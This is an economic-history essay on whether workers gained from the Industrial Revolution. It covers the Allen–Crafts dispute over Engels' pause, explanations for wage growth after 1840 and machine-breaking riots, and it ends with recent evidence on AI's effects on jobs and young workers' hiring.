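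The speed of mechanisation does not fully explain what happened to handloom weavers. Power looms took about twenty years to increase from 2,400 to 100,000, which would have given the trade some time to shrink. On the same assumptions, if nobody had started weaving after 1806, the number of handloom weavers would have fallen from 184,000 to about 120,000 by 1820. It instead rose to 240,000, so around 120,000 people must have entered the trade while its pay was collapsing. The young men who avoided bootmaking half a century later presumably had better choices, since most of them grew up after national wages had begun to rise.

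Living near the new jobs helped only people whom employers wanted to hire. Many handloom weavers lived close to the Lancashire mills, but the mills preferred women and young people, and middle-aged men stayed at their looms. Rural spinners were women, whom the mills did hire, but they lived too far away and could seldom leave their families. In bootmaking, artisan jobs declined in every English county, while Leicestershire and Northamptonshire each gained more than 30,000 bootmakers. A young man without a family could move there for work much more easily than a married shoe binder.

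Sex also affected how visible the losses were. A weaver who was short of work could still petition Parliament as a weaver. When a spinner lost her work, she usually became a dependant in her husband's household, and the loss appeared, if at all, in the parish accounts. Schneider thinks this is one reason economic historians overlooked the largest case of technological unemployment yet measured.

He also considers the mechanisation of hand spinning more damaging than most, because the trade employed so many people and the machines raised productivity so much. Bootmaking may be closer to the usual case, but its gentler outcome depended on steady demand for boots and slow change in production methods. Vipond concludes that when a technology spreads slowly, the main task is to create opportunities for young people rather than to retrain older workers. That would have been little help to spinners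 in the 1790s, who needed another source of income quickly.

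## Did wages across Britain fall behind output?

Hand spinners and handloom weavers lost heavily, but the average British worker may have fared differently. Friedrich Engels, later Marx's collaborator, thought that workers in general had gained nothing. In an 1845 book on the English working class, he accused industrialists of growing rich "on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared national wages and output and judged Engels largely right about the decades before he wrote.

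According to Allen, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period Engels' pause. Its worst years were 1800 to 1830, when by his figures output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow.

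This comparison uses the real consumption wage, which is money earnings divided by the prices of what workers buy. The earnings figures come from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who averaged the pay of manual workers across a wide range of occupations.

### How Allen estimated profits

Nobody in 1800 recorded the nation's total profits, so Allen found them by subtraction. He raised Feinstein's average earnings by 14 per cent to allow for salaried and self-employed people, then multiplied the result by the number of people at work to get the wage bill. He multiplied the average rent of land by the cultivated area to get total rent. He then subtracted wages and rent from national output and counted the rest as profit. This includes the return on housing and whatever business owners made beyond a normal salary for their own work.

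Dividing wages, rent and profit by output gives the share of each. On these estimates, the labour share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and regained its old level only around 1900. The profit share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40. Allen then divided profits by the value of the country's capital to get the profit rate, which rose from nearly 10 per cent to more than 20.

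Profit is calculated as what is left of output after wages and rent, so a mistake in any of those figures also makes the profit figure wrong. Suppose output is really £100 million, wages are £55 million and rent is £15 million, which leaves £30 million of profit. A historian who overestimates output by 5 per cent will overestimate profit by a sixth. The output estimates that Allen used also cover only five separate years between 1760 and 1860, and he filled in the years in between.

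Business records partly support the profit rate. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13 per cent in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Wool firms earned 12 to 16 per cent in the 1850s, but about half of their capital was credit to customers, so Allen estimates that they made over 20 per cent on their buildings and machines. That estimate holds only if they earned much less on the credit.

### Bread and cloth

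A second measure of the real wage, the real product wage, is the money wage divided by the prices of everything the economy produces. The two measures differ when the prices of what workers buy and what they make change at different rates.

Suppose a country has 100 workers who each earn 12 shillings a week and spend all of it on bread. Every week the country produces 1,500 loaves, which cost a shilling each, and 500 yards of cotton cloth, which cost a shilling a yard. New machines then double the output of cloth, and its price halves to sixpence a yard.

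| Each week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves | 1,500 at 1s. | 1,500 at 1s. |
| Yards of cloth | 500 at 1s. | 1,000 at 6d. |
| Value of output | 2,000s. | 2,000s. |
| Total wages | 1,200s. | 1,200s. |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% |
| Loaves each worker can buy | 12 | 12 |
| Output at the old prices | 2,000s. | 2,500s. |

The country produces 25 per cent more, and the whole gain goes to cloth buyers, who now get 1,000 yards for what 500 used to cost. Its workers eat no more than before, and their employers have not taken a larger share of the country's income.

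The average price of the country's output has fallen by a fifth. A wage of 12 shillings therefore buys as much of that output as 15 shillings bought before, so the product wage has risen by 25 per cent, the same as output per worker. The consumption wage has not risen. British workers did buy some cotton, so they gained a little from its falling price, but food took up much more of their budgets.

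Many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. An index of export prices relative to import prices fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so a given quantity of exports bought 44 per cent fewer imports. Some of the benefit of cotton machinery therefore went to foreign customers rather than to anyone in Britain.

The labour share depends on the product wage:

labour share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) ÷ (*Y*/*L*)

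Here *w* is the money wage, *L* is the number of workers, *p* is the average price of output and *Y* is the quantity of output. The labour share stays the same as long as the product wage, *w*/*p*, grows as fast as output per worker, *Y*/*L*. The price of bread matters only as one of the many prices in *p*. Mistakenly using the consumption wage in the example would make the labour share seem to fall from 60 to 48 per cent.

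### Crafts's revision

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts thought something like this had happened to Allen's figures. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he kept Feinstein's money wages and Allen's cost-of-living index but used newer output estimates, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had published in 2015. These included a yearly price index for all output, which Allen did not have.

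In the table, the first three columns are indices that start at 100 in 1770, and the last two are percentages of national income.

| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labour share (Crafts) | Labour share (Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1790 | 104.2 | 109.3 | 97.6 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
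| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7 | 49.9 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3 | 47.4 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

From 1770 to 1820 output per worker rose by about 16 per cent and the consumption wage by about 12 per cent. Crafts was more struck by how slowly both grew than by the gap between them. After fifty years of famous inventions, there was little extra output to share. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only about 13 per cent of workers even in 1851. Crafts estimates that steam engines added just 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830.

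Crafts calculated the labour share starting from Allen's figure of 55.8 per cent for 1800. By 1840 the product wage was 34.2 per cent higher than in 1800 and output per worker was 26.4 per cent higher, so the labour share was 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.264, or 59.2 per cent. The consumption wage had risen by only 16.3 per cent, and using it in the same formula gives 51.3 per cent, close to Allen's 49.0. Most of their disagreement about 1840 therefore comes from which prices they use to adjust wages.

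Prices explain less than half of the larger gap in 1860, when Allen puts labour's share at 44.4 per cent and Crafts puts it at 60.2. (Crafts's wage index implies a figure nearer 62.) Most of the other evidence favours Crafts. An earlier study of Britain's national accounts put the share at 57.8 per cent in 1856. Allen himself used 58 per cent for 1860 when he fitted a model of the economy to the data, although he used 68 per cent for 1770, so the share still fell by ten points. In 2019 he published estimates from social tables, in which people at the time listed the numbers and incomes of each class. These put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846, with no fall during most of the pause.

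Allen had anticipated the objection about prices. He recalculated the labour share with both wages and output in the money of the day, and it still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Cheap cloth cannot explain this fall. But the calculation relied on older estimates of national income by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, so part of the dispute is about how much Britain was producing.

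### Where the profits came from

Profits rose on Crafts's figures too, from 17.2 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860. He estimates that the profit rate rose from 9.8 to 16.9 per cent, which is still below Allen's estimate for 1860. Land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent of national income over the same period, while labour's share hardly changed. Crafts called this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche".

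Over the ninety years as a whole, profits gained mainly at the expense of rents, but in the first thirty they gained more from labour. Between 1770 and 1800 the share of profits rose by 8.7 percentage points, of which 5.2 came from labour and 3.5 from rents. After 1800 rents lost 9.8 points, and labour and profits both gained. On Crafts's figures, the labour share did fall for a time in the late eighteenth century, before power looms or steam engines were common, and he accepts that the name "Engels' pause" may suit that period.

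### Were wages higher than this?

Allen and Crafts both rely on Feinstein's money wages, but two other sets of estimates show considerably more wage growth. Between 1780 and 1840, the consumption wage rose by 46.5 per cent on Gregory Clark's figures and by 35.0 per cent on those of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, Clark (2010) concludes that real wages grew faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution, and that until recently unskilled workers had gained the most from modern growth.

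Clark's real wages grow faster than Feinstein's largely because he uses a different consumer price index. *Pessimism Preserved* (Allen, 2007) compares the two indices' components and finds that some of Clark's changes are improvements but many are mistakes. When Allen combined the best parts of both indices, the result was much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that wages pause even on Clark's index, though less severely.

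Clark also thinks that output per person grew more slowly, by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73 per cent in Crafts's earlier work. He argues that tax evasion had led historians to underestimate national income in 1801, and a higher starting point means slower growth afterwards. His evidence is the rents in charity records. Allen objects that these records cover new leases, whose rents rose ahead of the average during the wartime inflation. Three estimates made at the time put national income between £204 million and £243 million, in line with Deane and Cole's £232 million. These are good reasons to doubt Clark's output figures, but they do not affect his wage figures.

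In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) question the assumption, used by many historians to convert day wages into annual incomes, that labourers worked 250 days a year. They instead collected records of 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year, and added the value of their board and lodging. By comparing these annual incomes with day rates, they calculated that a day labourer would have needed to work under 150 days a year to earn as much in the Middle Ages, and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. They put the labour share below 60 per cent in the early stages of industrialisation and at about 65 per cent towards the end.

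If they are right, families had more to spend than Allen's figures suggest, but probably because they worked more days a year. A man who works 300 days instead of 250 at the same daily wage earns 20 per cent more, but only because he has given up fifty days of his own time.

The method also assumes that labourers could move freely between daily and yearly work and find as many days' work as they wanted. By 1871 only 16 per cent of hired farm workers were on yearly contracts. Humphries and Weisdorf tested the effect of letting day labourers earn slightly more than yearly workers, and their results changed little. But in the early nineteenth century the greater worry is that day labourers earned less, because farmers could leave them without work in winter.

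Crafts gives little argument for using Feinstein's wages, saying only that there is no good reason to prefer either of the other sets. But he points out that both would give a higher labour share by mid-century, so his finding that the share did not fall after 1800 doesn't depend on choosing optimistic wages.

### More recent estimates

In *Inequality in Pre-Industrial Europe (1260–1850)*, Federico, Nuvolari and Vasta (2021, in print 2023) start from the pay of unskilled men and adjust it for skill, sex and days worked. They find that the English labour share fell to about 39 per cent around 1798, its lowest point in six centuries, and had risen to 46.5 per cent by 1838. Their estimates are lower than everyone else's, but they follow a pattern much like Crafts's, with a fall before 1800 and a partial recovery afterwards.

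Federico and colleagues also distinguish labour's share of money income from its share of purchasing power, which were 60 and 48 per cent in the bread and cloth example. They find that the gap grew in England from the late eighteenth century, because basic foods rose in price much more than output in general. As in the example, workers' share of purchasing power was lower than their share of money income.

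New work on prices may narrow the dispute over living standards. Some price indices track the cost of a fixed basket of goods, although most people change what they buy when prices change. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, reconstructs the budgets of labouring families at eight dates and links them into one index. She finds that a fixed basket tends to exaggerate price rises during inflation, and that the indices differ significantly only from the later eighteenth century. If so, studies that use a fixed basket, including Humphries and Weisdorf's, may understate how much real wages grew during the wars with France.

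The most recent estimate comes from Kushnarev (2026), *Labour Market Concentration Since the British Industrial Revolution*, a master's dissertation that the London School of Economics issued as a working paper. It finds that the labour share generally rose from 1750 but fell sharply for about twenty years after 1845. It takes its early wage data from Humphries and Weisdorf, so it is not independent support for their findings.

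Men's wages would be an incomplete guide to living standards even if they were measured perfectly. They leave out what families produced and consumed themselves, which Burnette (2025) measures in *How not to measure the standard of living* using the accounts of nineteenth-century European families. They also leave out the earnings that families lost when hand spinning disappeared.

### Forty-six and twelve

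Writers on AI often cite Allen's first pair of figures without mentioning the dispute. Carl Benedikt Frey featured them prominently in *The Technology Trap* (2019) as a warning about what AI might do. In August 2025, a *Washington Post* column by James Pethokoukis also used Engels' pause to discuss AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a reply from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, called this history contested at best and possibly wrong.

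It is certainly contested. For the same sixty years, 1780 to 1840, the estimates are:

| Measure | Source | Rise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Allen | 46 |
| Output per worker | Allen's method, corrected by Crafts | 39 |
| Output per worker | Crafts, with the 2015 data | 38 |
| Consumption wage | Feinstein | 12 |
| Consumption wage | Feinstein's pay, Allen's prices | 18 |
| Consumption wage | Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
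| Consumption wage | Clark | 46.5 |
| Product wage | Crafts | 44 |

Crafts found that Allen's method should have shown output rising by 39 per cent, and that Allen's price index shows wages rising by 18 per cent. Those corrections alone reduce the gap from 34 percentage points to 21. The product wage rose slightly faster than output per worker from 1780, but starting in that year exaggerates its growth because it had fallen during the 1770s. From 1770 to 1840, the product wage rose by 40 per cent and output per worker by 44 per cent.

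But living standards did stall. All sides accept that consumption wages grew slowly until at least the 1810s and were clearly rising from the late 1830s. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes the stagnation to rapid population growth. On Crafts's figures, the consumption wage rose by less than 5 per cent between 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose by about 20 per cent.

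Historians still dispute how fast wages grew between the 1810s and the late 1830s, how fast output grew, and whether labour's share of income fell. Quoting the figures 46 and 12 by themselves makes these questions seem settled and suggests that employers kept the whole difference, when some of it came from statistical errors and some from food prices that did not fall with the price of cloth.

The end date of 1840 also matters. Over the next decade, the consumption wage rose by 17 per cent and output per worker by only 7 per cent. By 1850, both were about 50 per cent higher than in 1770.

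## Why did wages rise after about 1840?

On Crafts's figures, the British consumption wage rose by 30 per cent between 1830 and 1850, after hardly growing for a generation. Historians have attributed the rise to capital growth, cheaper food, new kinds of work and workers' growing power. Timing helps test these explanations, because a cause that took effect only in the 1860s cannot have started a rise that was clearly under way by the late 1830s.

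### Capital catching up

Allen thinks wages stalled because Britain had too little capital for its new technology and growing workforce, and rose once it had enough. He tested the idea with a model of the whole economy. Output, *Y*, depends on capital, *K*, land, *T*, and effective labour, *AL*, which is the number of workers multiplied by an index of technology:

*Y* = *f*(*AL*, *K*, *T*)

A 10 per cent improvement in technology has the same effect on output as 10 per cent more workers. Either one makes capital scarcer relative to effective labour, which raises the return on capital.

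Capital grows through investment. Household budgets from the period show that workers on average saved nothing, so in the model all investment comes from property owners. Capitalists invest 19.6 per cent of their profits and landlords 13.8 per cent of their rents. With Allen's figures for profits and rents, total investment is 7.5 per cent of national income in 1780 and 9.3 per cent in 1840. About 2.4 per cent of the existing capital wears out each year.

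Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace labour with capital, or capital with labour, when their relative cost changes. If it equals one, a 1 per cent fall in capital per unit of effective labour makes capital 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, and the split between profits and wages stays the same. Allen estimates that the elasticity was about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, the same fall makes capital about 5 per cent more expensive relative to labour, so profits rise about 4 per cent relative to wages. He thinks the elasticity was low because every new town job needed a certain amount of housing and streets, and because most trades had only one kind of equipment available. Estimates for modern economies range from about 0.2 to 1.

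The model produces both the pause in wages and the later recovery. After 1800 technology improves faster, capital becomes scarce, and most of the gains go to its owners. They invest a steady share of their larger profits, so capital grows faster. Once capital keeps pace with effective labour, wages rise along with output per worker.

Estimates of the capital stock fit this timing. In the table, growth in effective labour is workforce growth plus improvement in technology. The last column uses Crafts's estimates of technical progress, converted to Allen's measure. These estimates show less improvement after 1800.

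| Growth per year (%) | Capital | Effective labour (Allen's technology) | Effective labour (Crafts's technology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 1830–1860 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

In both sets of figures, capital fell behind before 1830 and gained ground afterwards. But in Crafts's figures, the shortfall between 1800 and 1830 was only 0.2 percentage points a year, which seems too small to explain a long stagnation by itself.

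Allen also used the model to test Marx's and Malthus's explanations for stagnant wages. Marx blamed labour-saving technology. When Allen held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not change, so there was no growth for wages to lag behind. Malthus expected population growth to cancel out any rise in demand for labour. When Allen removed population growth, wages rose almost as fast as output per worker and the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. Allen concludes that population growth and new technology held wages back only while capital was short.

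He rejected an older explanation, based on the work of the economist W. Arthur Lewis, in which surplus farm workers keep wages low until industry has absorbed them all. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the poor countries Lewis described, and British wages were already high by international standards.

Allen gave the model the income shares for 1770 and 1860 and used it to predict the years between. Its predictions closely matched his historical series, including the timing of the recovery. This match is weaker evidence for the model if Crafts is right, because the model predicted a steep fall in the labour share that Crafts thinks did not happen.

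Crafts's lower profit figures also make it harder to explain where the investment came from. Investment was about 11 per cent of national income in the 1830s and 1840s. Allen's model assumes that capitalists invested a fifth of their profits. By Allen's figures, they would have had to invest about a quarter to reach that level in 1840, and by Crafts's, about a third. Allen acknowledges that his model misses a boost to investment in the 1840s, which he thinks probably came from railway building.

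### Food, war and population

Allen's model has only one product, so it cannot distinguish a rise in wages from a fall in the price of food. Comparing the product wage with the consumption wage helps to separate the two. Between 1800 and 1830 the product wage grew by 0.59 per cent a year on Crafts's figures, but the consumption wage by only 0.15 per cent, because the prices of the goods workers bought rose relative to other prices. Between 1830 and 1860 the two wages grew at almost the same rate, 0.99 and 1.01 per cent a year.

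Annual growth in living standards therefore rose by 0.86 percentage points. Faster growth in the product wage accounts for 0.40 points, and the other 0.46 arose because the prices of what workers bought stopped rising faster than the prices of what they produced. Demand for labour may explain only about half of the improvement.

War and bad harvests raised food prices early in the century. Consumption wages did not recover quickly after the war ended in 1815, rising by only about 2 per cent between 1820 and 1830.

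Parliament also kept food prices up by taxing imported grain heavily under the Corn Laws, from 1815 until their repeal in 1846. Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The economic consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, estimated the effect of repeal with a model based on detailed accounts of the British economy in 1841. In the model, removing a 28 per cent tariff increased grain imports by nearly 70 per cent. The extra British demand raised the price of foreign grain by about 8 per cent before tax, so grain in Britain became only 5 per cent cheaper and food as a whole 1 per cent cheaper. Landowners lost about 3 per cent of their income, while workers and owners of capital gained about 1 per cent. The poorer 90 per cent of the population became about 0.5 per cent better off.

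Consumption wages rose by 17 per cent in the 1840s, so on these estimates repeal contributed very little. It also came after wages had begun to rise. The model leaves out slower effects, such as changes in investment, but these would have come even later. Cheap American grain did not arrive in quantity until the 1870s, so it cannot have started the rise in living standards, though it may have helped to sustain it.

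Population growth is better at explaining why wages rose slowly at first. Crafts calculates that the population growth rate increased from 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820. Before the Industrial Revolution, the economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. By 1820 the population was about 35 per cent larger than it would have been at that rate. Earlier, each 1 per cent of extra population had lowered wages by about 0.7 per cent, so Crafts multiplies 35 by 0.7 and concludes that this much extra population would once have reduced wages by about 25 per cent. Compounding the effect gives a fall nearer 19 per cent, but wages actually rose by 12 per cent.

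Crafts therefore regards slow wage growth as an achievement, a judgement he repeated in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021). Some families' pay had hardly risen in fifty years, but he is comparing wages with what they would have been without the new technology. His argument does not explain why wages rose later, because the workforce grew by 1.3 per cent a year both in the thirty years before 1830 and in the thirty years after.

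### New kinds of work

Acemoglu and Johnson place more weight on what the new technology was for. Employers base wages on how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can fall even while average output per worker rises. A power loom raises the average by doing what weavers used to do. But new tasks make an extra worker more valuable, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that railways and heavy industry created many of them. Manufacturers also began to hire more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, and American methods based on standard parts made unskilled workers more productive.

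This is plausible, but Acemoglu and Johnson give little evidence for it. They mainly cite their own 2023 book for the claim that new tasks mattered little before the railways and became widespread only after about 1850. Crafts points to a rise in the number of lower-middle-class families from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. The new work may therefore have spread earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson think. But these figures record people's social position, and a family could enter the lower middle class by keeping a shop, which was not a new task.

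Marx counted fewer than 100,000 workers in new industries in 1861, too few to have raised wages across the country by themselves. Counts like this leave out new work inside old trades, such as machinists' jobs in bootmaking, though those jobs appeared only in the late 1850s.

Steam power spread at about the right time to have helped raise wages. Crafts estimates that it added 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1830 and 1850, ten times its annual contribution in the previous thirty years, and 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870. However, these estimates do not show whether workers produced more by doing new tasks or by doing the same tasks with better equipment.

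Acemoglu and Johnson's account fits the long rise in wages after 1850 better than the earlier rise. The product wage had already risen by a third between 1830 and 1850, before they think new tasks became widespread.

### Power at work and in politics

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that workers needed enough power to claim a share of what they produced. They draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) covers the years from about 1780 to 1832. Thompson objected to economic historians who treated working people only as a labour force or as statistical data. He wanted to rescue the hand weavers, the Luddites and others who lost out from "the enormous condescension of posterity".

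In Thompson's account, a family of weavers had worked together at home, where they could talk, sing and choose their mealtimes. A man who entered a mill gave up most of this independence and became a servant or a "hand". Thompson accepted that most people were slightly better off by 1840 than their predecessors fifty years earlier, but he argued that they had experienced the change as a catastrophe. His argument is compatible with any of the wage series, because they don't measure independence. They also don't measure living conditions in the towns, such as the part of Manchester where, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

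Employers also had more power to set wages. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes that an Act of 1799 banned trade unions and collective bargaining. Factory owners, however, acted together freely. Acemoglu and Johnson cite contemporary reports that mill owners agreed not to hire workers who had left another local mill, which would have made it hard for a worker to get a rise by threatening to leave.

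The law changed slowly. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824, but a year later it passed a law that let courts punish many of the things strikers did. Until 1875, workers could go to prison for breaking their contracts. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older children, and an Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. By restricting the cheapest labour, these laws may have helped adult men earn more.

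Working men's votes cannot have started the rise in wages, because most men in England and Wales could not vote until 1884, more than forty years after the rise began. About one man in five could vote after the Reform Act of 1832, and about a third could in 1867. Unions had been legal since 1824, but in the 1830s and 1840s they were small and often short-lived.

Wages in cotton mills give some support to the argument about bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson find that cotton factory workers' real wages hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850, although their industry was among the most productive in the country. Rising productivity was not enough to raise pay in the mills. Weak bargaining power is one possible reason, but mill owners could also choose from a large supply of women and young people, and competition passed much of the productivity gain to buyers of cloth.

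### Did breaking machines work?

Some workers attacked machines rather than wait for the law to change. This was already an old tactic when the Luddite movement began. Murray State University's chronology lists a London sawmill attacked in 1768 and two dozen steam looms destroyed by Manchester weavers in 1792. In March 1811 framework knitters broke stocking frames at Arnold, near Nottingham, and by 1812 the Luddites had destroyed more than 800, according to Knitting Together. The government sent 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Macmillan's account calls the attacks "collective bargaining by riot", a way to pressure employers when lawful bargaining was impossible.

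Resistance could delay a machine for decades. According to EBSCO's account of the Luddites, powered machines for finishing woollen cloth had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, but skilled workers and small workshops had kept them out. Historians know less about why resistance broke out in some places and not others. Roberts (2017) complains in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters* that earlier accounts of the movement said much less about its geography than its causes.

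The Swing riots give better evidence on this point. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest between 1830 and 1832. Many of the targets were threshing machines, which separate grain from husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand, and a water-powered one about ten times as much.

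Caprettini and Voth found the machines by searching farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official surveys of agriculture. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of those with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

This comparison might be misleading, since farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. Early threshing machines were worth using only for wheat, which English farmers seldom grew on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots. Before 1830, clay made no clear difference to unrest, which fits the view that machines caused the riots. This is weak evidence, though, because so few riots were recorded in those years.

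The soil method implies that each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Incomplete records probably explain much of its size. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If about one machine in nine left a record, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would be about 0.7 per machine in use.

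The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth think this is because labourers near a town could take jobs there instead of rioting. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, since labourers who had lost their grazing depended more on wages.

The courts passed 252 death sentences after the riots, but the rioters may have achieved some of what they wanted. The historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote that "the thrashing machines did not return on anything like the old scale". In a 2019 revision of a working paper, Voth and Caprettini tested this by counting advertisements for threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853. A parish at the average distance from a machine-breaking riot, 32 kilometres, adopted 42 per cent more of these machines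 than a parish that had had a riot. It also had a third more inventors in the decade after the riots.

The article published the following year leaves these results out of its text. The riots were not random, so the affected parishes may have differed in other ways that discouraged investment. Farmers who had seen their neighbours' machines destroyed may also have stopped advertising their own. Even if adoption slowed, the effect was local and limited to farming. The slowdown may have preserved some winter work, but neither version of the study measures the effect on wages.

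### Explanations that overlap

Most of these causes could have worked together. Investment gave workers better equipment, and some of it created new tasks. Both would have increased competition for workers, which makes it easier for unions to win higher wages. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in growth when technology makes them more valuable and they have enough bargaining power.

Railways show why it is hard to measure each cause separately. They were a huge investment in the 1840s, which fits Allen's account. They also created jobs that had hardly existed before, such as driver and signalman, and carried food to the towns more cheaply. A rise in wages after a railway opened could have come from capital catching up, new tasks, cheaper food or some combination of the three.

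The labour share doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. If the elasticity of substitution is as low as Allen thinks, the share rises when capital grows faster than effective labour, but new tasks and stronger bargaining also raise it.

The profit rate should be more useful, because it ought to fall as capital becomes plentiful. In Crafts's figures, it fell from 15.9 per cent in 1840 to 12.9 per cent in 1850, which fits Allen's explanation. But it rose to 16.9 per cent by 1860, while wages stayed high. Small errors in Crafts's figures for wages or rents could also produce swings this large.

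National averages also show only one turning point, and several possible causes changed within twenty years of it, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Local records would allow many more comparisons. For example, if pay rose first where railways arrived, before unions had organised there, that would be evidence against bargaining power as the original cause. Separating the effect of new tasks from that of better equipment would require records of what people did at work as well as what they earned.

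## What has AI done to jobs and pay so far?

Economists studying AI have far better data than historians of the 1840s, including monthly payrolls, tax registers and logs of individual programmers' work. They still disagree about its effects, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. By December 2026 there was little sign that AI had reduced employment overall. The clearest sign of harm was that employers were hiring people in their early twenties less often for jobs that AI can partly do, though economists dispute how much of this AI caused.

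### The national figures

US unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with mass displacement of workers, but hiring was weak. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The labour force also shrank by 178,000, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. The economist Dean Baker pointed out that the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The unemployment rate reflects all these influences as well as any effect of AI.

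Counting the jobs that companies say they have cut because of AI is not a reliable way to measure its effect on employment. The count leaves out jobs that AI creates, such as those in building data centres, and doesn't show whether the dismissed people found other work. It also depends on what companies announce. A firm that cuts jobs because it has lost customers may prefer to blame AI, and a firm that stops replacing people who leave announces nothing.

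The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects in the mix of occupations. It groups jobs by exposure, the proportion of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the most exposed ones. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure hardly changed. The Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

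The think tank EIG (2025) found that unemployment had risen faster among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed. But the two groups differ in many other ways. The most exposed workers have more education and higher pay, and 70 per cent of the least exposed are men. A slump in building work, for example, would raise unemployment among the least exposed and could hide an effect of AI on office workers.

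### Young workers in exposed jobs

National tests can also miss harm to a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Nearly half of the June 2026 shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 per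 cent of young people in exposed jobs lost them.

Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than in 2022, and the rate fell at least as much as it did for young people in other jobs. Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell behind because employers hired fewer new workers. Experienced workers hardly suffered, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

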